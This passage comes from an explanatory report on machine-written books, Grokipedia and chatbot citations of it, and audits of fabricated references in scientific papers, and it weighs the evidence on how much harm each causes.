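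Fraiman quotes a more worrying passage from another flagged book, credited to "Elaine Wilder". The narrator's mother has severe bladder infections that medicine seems unable to cure. She takes echinacea tincture once or twice a day, and the infections never return. A reader who copied her might put off seeing a doctor while an infection spread to the kidneys. Fraiman rightly objects to the miracle cure and to the lack of warnings about side effects and interactions with other medicines. But Fraiman also says that good trials show echinacea can treat urinary tract infections, which is doubtful, since most trials of the herb concern colds. Journalists and detection companies are not well placed to judge herbal medicine, and a pharmacist would probably find different faults in these books.

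In a herbal remedy book, the most dangerous mistake is probably a misidentified plant. A reviewer of *Herbal Synergies*, quoted by Dibia, wrote that its author did not exist and that the book had "photos of the wrong plants". *Risks of Using AI in Herbalism*, from the Chestnut School of Herbal Medicine, also warns of misidentified plants and mushrooms in the photographs of AI-written books. Neither source specifies which plants were confused, so it is impossible to tell whether the mistakes would poison anyone.

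Reviewers are also unreliable judges of who wrote a book. Dibia found two who called books AI-generated even though the books were published in 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT. Of the 36 reviews that clearly alleged AI authorship, only two relied mainly on factual errors. More often, the reviews cited style or thin content, or gave no reason.

A book can also harm readers by the way it addresses them. In May 2025 the *Guardian* reported on apparently machine-written books about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on sale at Amazon. Originality.ai checked samples from eight of them for the newspaper, and its AI detector scored every one at 100%. A man recently diagnosed with ADHD said one such book contained random anecdotes, historical mistakes and a warning that friends and family would not forgive the emotional damage he inflicted. He considered this harmful. He was speaking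 as a patient, not a psychiatrist, but the warning could plausibly hurt someone looking for help, and a check of names, dates and doses would miss it.

Originality.ai has since tried to measure accuracy. For Fraiman's *63% of All Religious Books on Amazon are Likely AI-Written* (2026), the company ran 2,034 religious books through its AI detector and its automated fact-checker. The sample included 138 books on witchcraft, some of which give herbal recipes. The detector flagged 78% of the witchcraft books as likely AI-written, and the fact-checker marked 53% of their checkable claims as potentially false.

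Those two numbers should not be connected, because the fact-checker's results seem to depend mainly on subject matter. Books on atheism had the highest share of doubtful claims, 58%, but the detector flagged only 40% of those books. Books on Satanism had the lowest share of likely AI text, 22%, yet the fact-checker marked more than half of their claims as doubtful. Fraiman calls the fact-checker "by no means definitive" and did not compare flagged with unflagged books on the same subject.

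The herbal study needs that comparison. Herbalists and pharmacists could read a random sample of the 558 books without knowing which ones the detector had flagged, and list every instruction that could injure someone. This would show how common dangerous errors are and whether machine-written books contain more of them.

### Dangerous books by human authors

People were selling bad medical advice on Amazon long before they could generate it by machine. For *Selling Misleading “Cancer Cure” Books on Amazon*, Zenone, van Schalkwyk and colleagues (2024) searched the site for "cancer cure" on 3 August 2023 and examined the first 1,000 English-language books. They judged 494 of them (49%) misleading, meaning that the title or description promoted a treatment without scientific support as a way to cure or meaningfully treat cancer. On the first page of results, the one most shoppers see, 23 of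 the 33 books were misleading.

One book's description promised a cure for bone cancer "within a month or maybe within a week", and another book was about a person who had supposedly cured advanced colon cancer with carrot juice. About a third of the misleading books (169) attacked conventional treatments such as chemotherapy, and a patient who believes them may refuse a treatment that works.

Zenone and colleagues did not read the books, and their search term was bound to turn up people selling cures. But their method was careful. A second researcher rechecked a tenth of the decisions without seeing the original verdicts and agreed with all of them.

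Zenone and colleagues do not mention AI. They searched eight months after ChatGPT's release, so language models may have written a few of the books, but the problem was older. They cite a 2014 newspaper report about misleading self-published books on Ebola.

Their 49% is the share of books that make false promises, whoever wrote them, so it isn't comparable with Originality.ai's 82%, which is the share that a model probably helped to write, regardless of content. The cancer data could help to connect the two figures because the researchers recorded each book's year of publication. Someone could repeat the search today and see whether the share of misleading books has risen among those published since 2023.

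Machine-written books can also repeat human misinformation. Of the 558 herbal titles, 19 referred to Alfredo Bowman, known as "Dr. Sebi". Bowman, a late Honduran herbalist without a medical degree, promoted herbs for cancer and AIDS. Another ten named Barbara O'Neill, whom the Australian state of New South Wales has banned from giving medical advice. A model trained on books by or about such people can give dangerous advice without inventing anything. Publishing that advice would then increase the number of books that appear to agree with them.

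### Textbooks and exam guides

Academic publishers have the editors and reviewers that self-published herbals lack, but they can still release books with faulty references. In April 2025, Springer Nature published *Mastering Machine Learning: From Basics to Advanced*, an introductory textbook that sold as an e-book for $169. After a tip from a reader, Retraction Watch checked 18 of the book's 46 references for its article *Springer Nature book on machine learning is full of made-up citations*. Two-thirds of those either did not exist or contained substantial errors, and three researchers whose work the book supposedly cited confirmed the problems. Retraction Watch reported that readers had accessed the book 3,782 times by 26 June.

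The publisher then checked all 46 references, could not verify 25 of them and retracted the book. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature retracts book with fake citations* (2025) calls such references a hallmark of text from language models. The passage it quotes from the retraction notice gives the missing sources as the reason, without mentioning AI or whether the book's explanations of machine learning were correct. A beginner who learned a method wrongly from the book would lose time and perhaps marks, but would not be physically harmed.

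The case matters for safety because a book on anaesthetics can go through the same limited review as one on machine learning. According to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature to start issuing expressions of concern for books* (2026), publishers have traditionally asked a reviewer to read only the proposal and one chapter of an academic book. An error in any other chapter could reach print without an outside expert seeing it. Springer Nature is now considering changes to its review process and will attach public notices of concern to some books while it investigates them.

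The company opened 124 investigations into books in 2022, 207 in 2023, 217 in 2024 and 210 in 2025. These figures cover plagiarism, disputed authorship and other problems as well as AI, so they don't measure the number of machine-written textbooks. The number of investigations rose in 2023 and has hardly changed since, although Retraction Watch reports that generative AI has caused a surge in submissions.

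In a comment under the retraction story, a reader quotes what look like chatbot replies left in two chapters of a book closer to practical engineering, an Elsevier volume on electric vehicles and power grids. One begins "I don't have access to real-time data". The other introduces an extended version of "the proposed approach" that includes a section of simulation or experimental results, which raises the question of whether anyone ran the experiments. The claim comes from the commenter, not Retraction Watch's reporters, but the comment gives page numbers that anyone with the book can check.

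Dibia found six reviews alleging that AI wrote exam guides for the CompTIA certificates, which IT technicians earn to show employers that they can maintain and secure computers. Four of the reviews were about the same book from Packt, an established technical publisher. The reviewers complained about the writing or gave no evidence, and none pointed to an invented author or a leftover chatbot reply. Such guides follow a published list of exam topics, so they tend to sound formulaic whoever writes them.

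### Practical manuals

Reimers and Waldfogel's categories give a rough idea of where AI-written manuals for home use may be concentrated. In their ranking of Amazon categories by share of AI books between 2023 and 2025, cookbooks came fourth; crafts, hobbies and home eighth; and engineering and transportation fifteenth. Each category mixes safety-critical books with harmless ones, and the ranking measures AI authorship rather than errors.

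Home canning would be a good place to start checking, because a small mistake can kill and the correct methods are public. Spores of the bacterium that causes botulism survive boiling water. Low-acid foods such as green beans therefore need a pressure canner, which heats them to about 116°C, while most jams and acidic fruits need only a boiling-water bath. If a guide gave the boiling-water method for green beans, a jar could look, smell and taste normal but contain a deadly toxin. The US Department of Agriculture publishes tested methods and times for each food, so a researcher could buy a few dozen recent canning books and compare them line by line with its tables.

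## Machine-written reference works in catalogues and chatbot answers

An unchecked canning guide can turn up in a library catalogue or a Google search, and readers may assume from its presence there that someone has checked it. A web page gains credibility in a similar way when a chatbot cites it. In both cases, software often selects the text without checking its accuracy.

### From self-publishing to the library catalogue

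Most printed books carry an ISBN, a number that identifies a particular edition so that shops and libraries can order it. Publishers get these numbers from a national agency, which does not read the books, and Amazon gives them free to people who publish paperbacks through its service. A herbal by an invented author can therefore have an ISBN, just as a pharmacology textbook can.

Catalogues then record the title, author and description that the publisher supplied. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, also has entries for works that do not exist.

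404 Media searched Google Books in April 2024 for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT's answers at the time, and found dozens of books containing it. Some were human-written books about chatbots, but most on the first eight pages of results appeared to be machine-written and had nothing to do with AI. One, a Twitter marketing guide published in March 2024, described how the site verified accounts as of September 2021, before Elon Musk bought the company and changed the process. A drug handbook that was two and a half years out of date could lack a safety warning.

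The search could find only books whose publishers had forgotten to delete the phrase, so it doesn't show how many machine-written books Google had indexed.

Google replied that the books had appeared for "an uncommon, specific search query". Few people do search for leftover chatbot phrases, but someone looking up a rare plant also types an uncommon, specific query. Google added that none of the books had affected its Ngram Viewer, which charts how often words appear in print over time. The company did not remove the books that 404 Media had flagged or say whether it had a policy for filtering out such titles.

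Libraries have more reason to be selective, but some have little control over what they lend. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library*, from February 2025, explains that American public libraries lend e-books mainly through two companies, OverDrive and Hoopla. OverDrive lets librarians choose individual titles, but Hoopla requires them to accept its entire catalogue and pay for whatever patrons borrow. The only limit they can set is a maximum price per loan.

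One of the books on Hoopla was *Fatty Liver Diet Cookbook*, credited to Magda Tangy. The reporter found no other trace of Tangy online, and a detection company rated the author's portrait 85% likely to be AI-generated. A patron with liver disease could have borrowed the book without any librarian having chosen it, and might well have trusted it more because it came from the library.

Hoopla acted within days. A follow-up report by 404 Media describes two emails that the company sent to librarians that month. Hoopla had removed the cookbook, several publishers and authors, and nearly all summaries of other people's books. One publisher's list fell from hundreds of summaries to about a dozen. Libraries could also opt out of all titles that publishers had tagged as AI-generated. Like Amazon's declarations, these tags depend on publishers' honesty.

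The clean-up was incomplete. In April 2025, *Public libraries confronted with influx of AI-generated audiobooks* (Genson, 2025) reported that a library in Birmingham, Michigan, had been finding AI-generated books on Hoopla. Sarah Lamdan of the American Library Association, quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Slop Is Already In Your Public Library*, wanted catalogues to identify such books clearly so borrowers would know what they were getting.

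Until catalogues do that, librarians have to check each suspicious book themselves. One librarian, quoted by FlowingData (2025), looks up what else the author has written. Thirty titles from the past two years, none with a review, suggest a machine-written book. This check exposed "Kimberly Thorpe", the supposed doctor with 37 books. It takes a few minutes per title and does not show whether the recipes are safe.

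### An encyclopedia written by a chatbot

Grokipedia is a much larger reference work and is openly machine-written. Musk's AI company, xAI, launched it on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 entries, which the company's language model, Grok, writes and revises. Tuquero (2025) reports in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* that Musk promised it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Readers cannot edit entries, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

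Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia in its first days and compared it with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia had only about 12% as many articles, but their subjects accounted for 69% of Wikipedia's page views that month. Much of the text came from Wikipedia. Grokipedia labelled 56% of its entries as adapted from Wikipedia, and some of the others also contained passages copied word for word.

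Grokipedia copied one passage, about the Mejia power station in India, from Wikipedia without crediting it. Both entries described the plant as "Commissioned on 1996", with the same grammatical error. If Wikipedia had given the wrong year, a reader who compared the two entries would have found the same wrong year in both.

The two encyclopedias differ more in the sources they cite. Triedman and Mantzarlis used a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate websites for reliability. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert have since revised their study, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), with data from September 2026. They sorted nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 pairs of articles by type of source. The articles cover subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most often.

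| Measure | Date | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | October 2025 | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | October 2025 | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted site | October 2025 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to academic works | September 2026 | About 27% | About 10% |
| Citations to news reports | September 2026 | 43.5% | 30.9% |
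| Citations per 1,000 words | September 2026 | 34.0 | 21.8 |

The first three rows somewhat favour Wikipedia, because its own editors drew up the list and try to follow it. The list also covers only 880 sites. But Triedman and Mantzarlis got a similar result from reliability scores based on outside experts' ratings. Triedman disclosed part-time work for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation. Sites in the upper part of the reliability scale received 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 21% of Grokipedia's. The worst-rated sites were rare in both. Grokipedia cited three of them 180 times in total, and by subtraction about 100 of those citations went to Natural News, which spreads conspiracy theories about vaccines. Wikipedia cited none of the three.

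The two studies seem to disagree on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cited most, and only two among Wikipedia's top 100. The results probably differ because Wikipedia often links to scholarly books through Google Books or the Internet Archive. A count of web addresses misses those books, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each citation by the work itself. The studies also covered different articles, nearly a year apart.

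Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that, across science, technology and medicine combined, academic works made up 35% of citations in the average Wikipedia article and 25% in the average Grokipedia article. Companies' publications about their own business made up 11% in Wikipedia and 19% in Grokipedia. If that pattern holds for drugs, Grokipedia cites manufacturers more and published trials less than Wikipedia does. But only 73 of the 1,000 article pairs covered these subjects, and the researchers did not test whether any source supported the sentence it was attached to.

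Grokipedia also supplies references at an unusually steady rate of about 21 per 1,000 words, regardless of article length. Wikipedia's rate varies much more, possibly because human editors add references where somebody has challenged a claim, while Grok adds them as a standard part of the format.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's references include 1,050 links to conversations that users of X, Musk's social network, had with the chatbot Grok. The entry on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one of them for a sentence about how his government dealt with the aftermath of a food contamination scandal. The user had begun by asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok ended its answer by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", but the sentence in the encyclopedia omits this caution.

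This is circular citation without a journalist in between, because a model wrote a claim and the same model, or a closely related one, cited it as evidence. Such links were rare, roughly one citation in 40,000, and the sentence about Verhofstadt may be accurate.

### Are the medical entries accurate?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of Grokipedia's medical or safety entries, though a 2014 study of Wikipedia used a suitable method. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared German Wikipedia's statements about 100 common drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The statements agreed with the textbooks 99.7% of the time, but Wikipedia had only about 84% of the textbooks' information. The gaps were largest for how the body absorbs and eliminates a drug, which affects how much is safe to take and how often.

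Other studies have been less favourable. A review from McGill University describes the results on Wikipedia's drug information as "all over the map", partly because each study examines a small sample at one moment. Researchers studying Grokipedia would face the same difficulty, and would also need to separate entries copied from Wikipedia, which inherit its accuracy, from those that Grok wrote or rewrote. At launch, most of Grokipedia's biology entries carried a notice that they came from Wikipedia, but Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe more recent versions as less dependent on Wikipedia's text.

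The closest evidence comes from an experiment with other models. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles entirely from memory, then checked the claims against Wikipedia and a selection of web pages. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, they could confirm 68.4% of the claims by one model, GPT-5 mini. Only 1.2% contradicted the evidence, and they could neither confirm nor refute the remaining 30.5%.

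The unconfirmed claims matter most for a handbook. They may well be true, but a reader who wants to check the dose of a herb has nothing to check it against. On subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, the share of confirmed claims fell to 57.6%. Grok can look things up while writing, so its figures could be better or worse than these.

### Citations in chatbot answers

In January 2026 the *Guardian* tested GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The model cited Grokipedia nine times in answering "more than a dozen different questions", according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* names two of the subjects, the Iranian government's ties to a telephone company and Richard Evans, a British historian who testified as an expert in a libel case about Holocaust denial.

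The model used other sources for famous controversies. The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that the model did not cite Grokipedia on topics including media bias against Donald Trump, the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and the HIV/AIDS epidemic.

Reporters chose these questions, so the nine citations cannot be used to estimate a rate. A much larger count comes from Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. Hart (2026) reports Ahrefs’s figures for five services in *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, an article for The Verge.

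| Service | Answers citing Grokipedia | Prompts tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 263,000 | 13.6 million | 1.9% |
| Google Gemini | 8,600 | 9.5 million | 0.09% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7,700 | 14 million | 0.06% |
| Google AI Overviews | 567 | 120 million | 0.0005% |
| Perplexity | 2 | 14 million | Almost zero |

English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the ChatGPT answers, or about 21%.

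Ahrefs's figure of 1.9% probably overstates how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia in ordinary use. Another marketing company, Profound, told Hart that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations each day. Ahrefs counted answers rather than citations, and one answer can contain several citations. But even at ten citations per answer, the Ahrefs figure would be about 0.2% of citations, ten times Profound's upper estimate. The companies must have tracked very different questions, and neither set necessarily resembles what people ask ChatGPT.

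How a chatbot presents the source also matters. Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told Hart that Google's AI Overviews usually listed Grokipedia alongside several others, while ChatGPT often placed it among the first sources.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints", filters out links associated with severe harms, and shows its sources so that users can judge them. xAI did not answer The Verge's request for comment. OpenAI's approach leaves much of the checking to users. Those who follow the link to Grokipedia will find a long, orderly article with dozens of footnotes, and they have to click through the footnotes as well to discover that one leads to a chatbot.

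These counts cover machine-written text that chatbots cite, not text used to train them, a distinction that Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT found to be sourcing data from AI-generated content* rightly makes. They do not show how many of the answers were wrong. They also cover only one website, which is easy to count because it is known to be written by a model. Measuring all the machine-written pages that chatbots cite would require running an AI-text detector on a large sample of cited pages and correcting for its mistakes, as with the herbal books.

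### Why obscure topics are most exposed

A search on a well-known subject finds hundreds of established pages, and a new encyclopedia seldom ranks above them. *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reports that Grokipedia's average position in Google's results was about 41st, compared with about 12th for Wikipedia. A chatbot that reads only the top results will therefore usually miss Grokipedia.

An obscure question may have only a few relevant pages on the web. A machine-written entry with the subject's exact name in its title can then be one of the best matches, even if the language model had little information to write it from. The Ahrefs count fits this explanation, because its 263,000 ChatGPT answers cited about 95,000 different Grokipedia pages, fewer than three answers per page on average, rather than a handful of popular entries. In the extreme case, such as the invented disease bixonimania,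 every page about a subject may be false.

Models also write less reliably about such subjects, if Saeed and Razniewski's results are a guide, and fewer readers know enough to notice a mistake. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found that at Grokipedia's launch, Grok was more likely to rewrite a little-read Wikipedia article than a popular one with a similar number of references and recent edits. References had a stronger effect than readership, though, and Grok was most likely to rewrite well-sourced articles.

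None of the reported tests asked about a rare plant or an unusual drug combination. It is reasonable to expect the same pattern for those questions, because the search works the same way, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### How quickly the citations fell

Chatbots seem to use Grokipedia more, relative to Wikipedia, than people do. Law reports that by March 2026 Ahrefs had counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. For visits from search engines, the ratio was 1 to 1,615.

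By then the site was already in decline. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reports that it lost ground in Google's results in late January and early February. ChatGPT and Google's two AI search features began to cite it less in the same weeks. Peec AI, which tracks such citations, explains that chatbots find pages through search engines, so a site that drops in Google's rankings disappears from the material they draw on. It cites evidence that ChatGPT uses Google extensively. The timing is consistent with this explanation, although each company could also have demoted the site for its own reasons.

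Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia* reports that citations of Grokipedia in AI Overviews fell 87% between 10 January and 1 April. The same marketing blog dates the first of these citations to 3 October, more than three weeks before Grokipedia launched, so its figures may be unreliable. But Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) also shows the decline continuing in April, and an August update reports further drops.

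It is mostly helpful that several chatbots rely on one company's search rankings, because a change in those rankings may remove a dangerous page from their answers within weeks. But the chatbots can also start using the same bad page at once, and a user who asks two of them for a second opinion may get the same source twice.

Correcting the page itself can take much longer. *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (Guyot, 2026) reported in August that no article appeared to have changed since 24 April, while readers' corrections piled up and xAI gave no explanation. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) said that hardly anyone had noticed. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that Grok had resumed checking some entries and processing suggestions by the end of September. A reader who pointed out a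 wrong dose in May would therefore have waited about five months.

Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, wrote in November that Grokipedia shows AI is good at finding details in remote corners of the internet. That is an advantage on obscure topics, provided that somebody checks the details.

### Wikipedia's rules and its smallest editions

Wikipedia, which does not rely on expert review either, protects against errors mainly by letting any reader correct a page at once and by keeping a history of who changed what. Its rules forbid original research and require that readers be able to trace information to a reliable published source. Programs have long helped enforce these rules. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that bots made about 16% of the edits to English Wikipedia by 2009, mostly on narrow tasks such as undoing vandalism and repairing links.

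In 2025, volunteers on the English Wikipedia adopted rules against using language models to write articles from scratch. Since August of that year, administrators have been able to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it shows clear signs that a model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. These signs include a chatbot's remarks to its user left in the text and references to works that do not exist.

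Like 404 Media's search of Google Books, this rule catches careless people. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and adds genuine references can get past it. An editor then has to read the references to check whether they support the article, which takes far longer than generating the text. There may also be fewer editors to do this. Gildersleve (2025) warns in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* that AI tools are taking Wikipedia's audience as well as its content, and its editors come from that audience.

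Wikipedia's small-language editions have few editors. The Greenlandic edition had filled with machine-translated articles, many added by people who could not read the language. Kenneth Wehr, who had maintained it for years, asked for it to be closed, and in 2025 the committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions agreed.

Closing the Greenlandic Wikipedia may also have protected later translation software. Such software is trained on whatever text exists in a language, and Wikipedia can be a large part of what is online in a language with as few speakers as Greenlandic. A program trained on bad machine translations could repeat their mistakes in new text, which other volunteers might then paste into Wikipedia.

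## Citations of papers that do not exist

Medical journals now also contain references to works that nobody wrote, one of the signs that let Wikipedia's administrators delete an article quickly. Researchers can count these references more easily than other fabrications because they can check whether a cited paper exists, while a false sentence about a drug may take an expert to spot. In May 2026 two groups published counts covering millions of papers. Their rates for biomedical articles differ by a factor of about 65, largely because the groups checked different references over different periods.

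An invented reference can look convincing. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), reproduces one that an AI model generated during a 2025 study. The paper it cites does not exist, but the three supposed authors have published together on related subjects. The page numbers are plausible for the volume, and the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign to papers, begins like others from the same journal. The feature also describes an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health. Nearly 20% of the 176 references were invented, and 45% of the rest contained errors.

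Authors can add such references without meaning to deceive. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a commentary on the ageing brain that the American journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors used Microsoft Copilot to turn entry numbers from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, into formatted references. They did not check the results, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases.

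### Counting titles that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Three of their four collections, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles, from which they took a 10% sample. They narrowed the references down in four steps:

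1. Software looked up each title in two large databases of academic papers, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removed entries that did not seem to be academic references, leaving 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers cleaned up badly extracted titles and searched again, leaving 1.54%.
4. They looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. A reference counted as real if the search found a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with that title.

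An unmatched title may still belong to a real paper, perhaps one in an obscure journal or with a typing error in the reference. Such failures happened before language models too, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the old rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to language models:

estimated invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models

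| Collection | Estimated invented share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimated 146,932 non-existent references in the four collections in 2025.

The method gives a total but doesn't show which references are invented. It also assumes ordinary matching failures stayed constant. If authors began to cite more works that the databases do not cover, the excess would include some of them. But the timing and pattern point to language models. The rise was steepest from mid-2024, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44).

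Most of the increase came from papers with only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by 0.1 points. A reader who spot-checks two or three references in a paper with only a few bad ones will probably find that those checked are all real.

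Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these were apparently invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the manuscripts containing the rest for other faults.

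Peer review removed few of the non-existent references in papers that journals went on to publish. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected. Joe Shockman, head of Grounded AI, which sells reference checks to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published papers. Both findings could be right if journals stop invented references mainly by rejecting whole papers and seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

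### The *Lancet* audit

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for individual invented references in 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central articles dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number.

For each reference, software fetched the record with the cited number and compared its title with the cited title. Automatic filters and a language model excluded differences caused by abbreviations or formatting slips. The software then searched for the remaining cited titles in PubMed, OpenAlex, Google Scholar and Crossref, a registry of DOIs. A reference counted as an ordinary error if the software found its title under a different number, and as fabricated if it found the title in none of them.

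The search found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026 up to mid-February. In a test on 500 entries, three reviewers put the software's precision at 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated may not have been. The test did not estimate how many fabricated references the software missed.

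CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports from the letter that 2,564 (91%) of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In the worst example it describes, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references between them, which suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Language models may therefore be only part of the explanation, though paper mills can use them too.

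The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the flagged papers at the time of the audit. Many of the papers were recent, and their publishers may not have known about the problem, but publishers do not always correct a paper even when they know. In November 2025 a pharmaceutical journal published a paper citing a nonexistent *Nature* article attributed to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. The paper was still unchanged twelve months later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

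### Why the two rates differ

In the *Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 citations of nonexistent papers among 97.1 million references checked, or about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate in PubMed Central at 0.27% in August 2025. Their estimate for that month alone, 8,140, is twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

The difference in dates explains part of the gap. The *Lancet* audit began in 2023, when such references were rare, so its overall rate is lower than its recent one. In the last quarter of 2025, it found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated, which reduces the gap from a factor of 65 to about 20.

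Most of the rest probably arises because Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number. They describe these as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not index, but an invented paper has no PubMed record either, and so no number of its own. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that publishers or PubMed Central usually add the numbers with matching software. If so, an invented reference could enter the audit only if that software linked it to the wrong paper, or if an author or a chatbot had supplied a number.

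The excluded references could plausibly account for the whole of the remaining gap, since a little over 1% of them would have to be invented. Nobody has checked a sample. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured may also include some real works missing from the databases, which would lower the required share.

Naddaf and Quill's own count suggests that the *Lancet* figure is too low. With Grounded AI, they screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 contained a reference to something that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the *Lancet* rate for the same year. They would probably have found more if they had checked more papers by hand. However, the sample covered all subjects, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

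The *Lancet* audit's count is therefore best read as a minimum. The audit is more useful for showing the trend, because Topaz and colleagues applied the same method to every year. Both groups, using different methods, found a steep rise from mid-2024.

### A 17% rate that became 0.14%

An error in a checking method can make a real reference look invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the preprint's other numbers, İlter rechecked the data and withdrew the result in a corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026).

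The original software read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear. It frequently joined a valid DOI to the text after it, tried to look up the combined string, and recorded the failure as an invented identifier. It also counted fragments of tables as references, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files, searched several databases and judged the doubtful cases individually, with help from an AI assistant. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 (0.14%) were apparently invented. None of the 13 was among the 939 that the first version had called "phantoms". At least 652 of the 939 were real works, correctly cited, and another 208 did not match any reference in the papers.

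Nine of the 13 citations were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of these gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so checking that the number worked would have seemed to confirm them. The initial automatic check had marked only five of the 13 as likely inventions and classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones.

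Eleven of the 13 were in two papers. İlter's statistical range, 0.08% to 0.25%, treats the references as independent, so this clustering makes the real uncertainty wider. Another sample of 50 papers could easily give a rate several times higher or lower. No second person checked the verdicts.

Other researchers also had to discard most of their software's results after checking them by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but they confirmed a non-existent reference in only 295, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Only about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a non-existent one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flags.

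In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. They also closely examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the reference was correct and the publisher's database was wrong.

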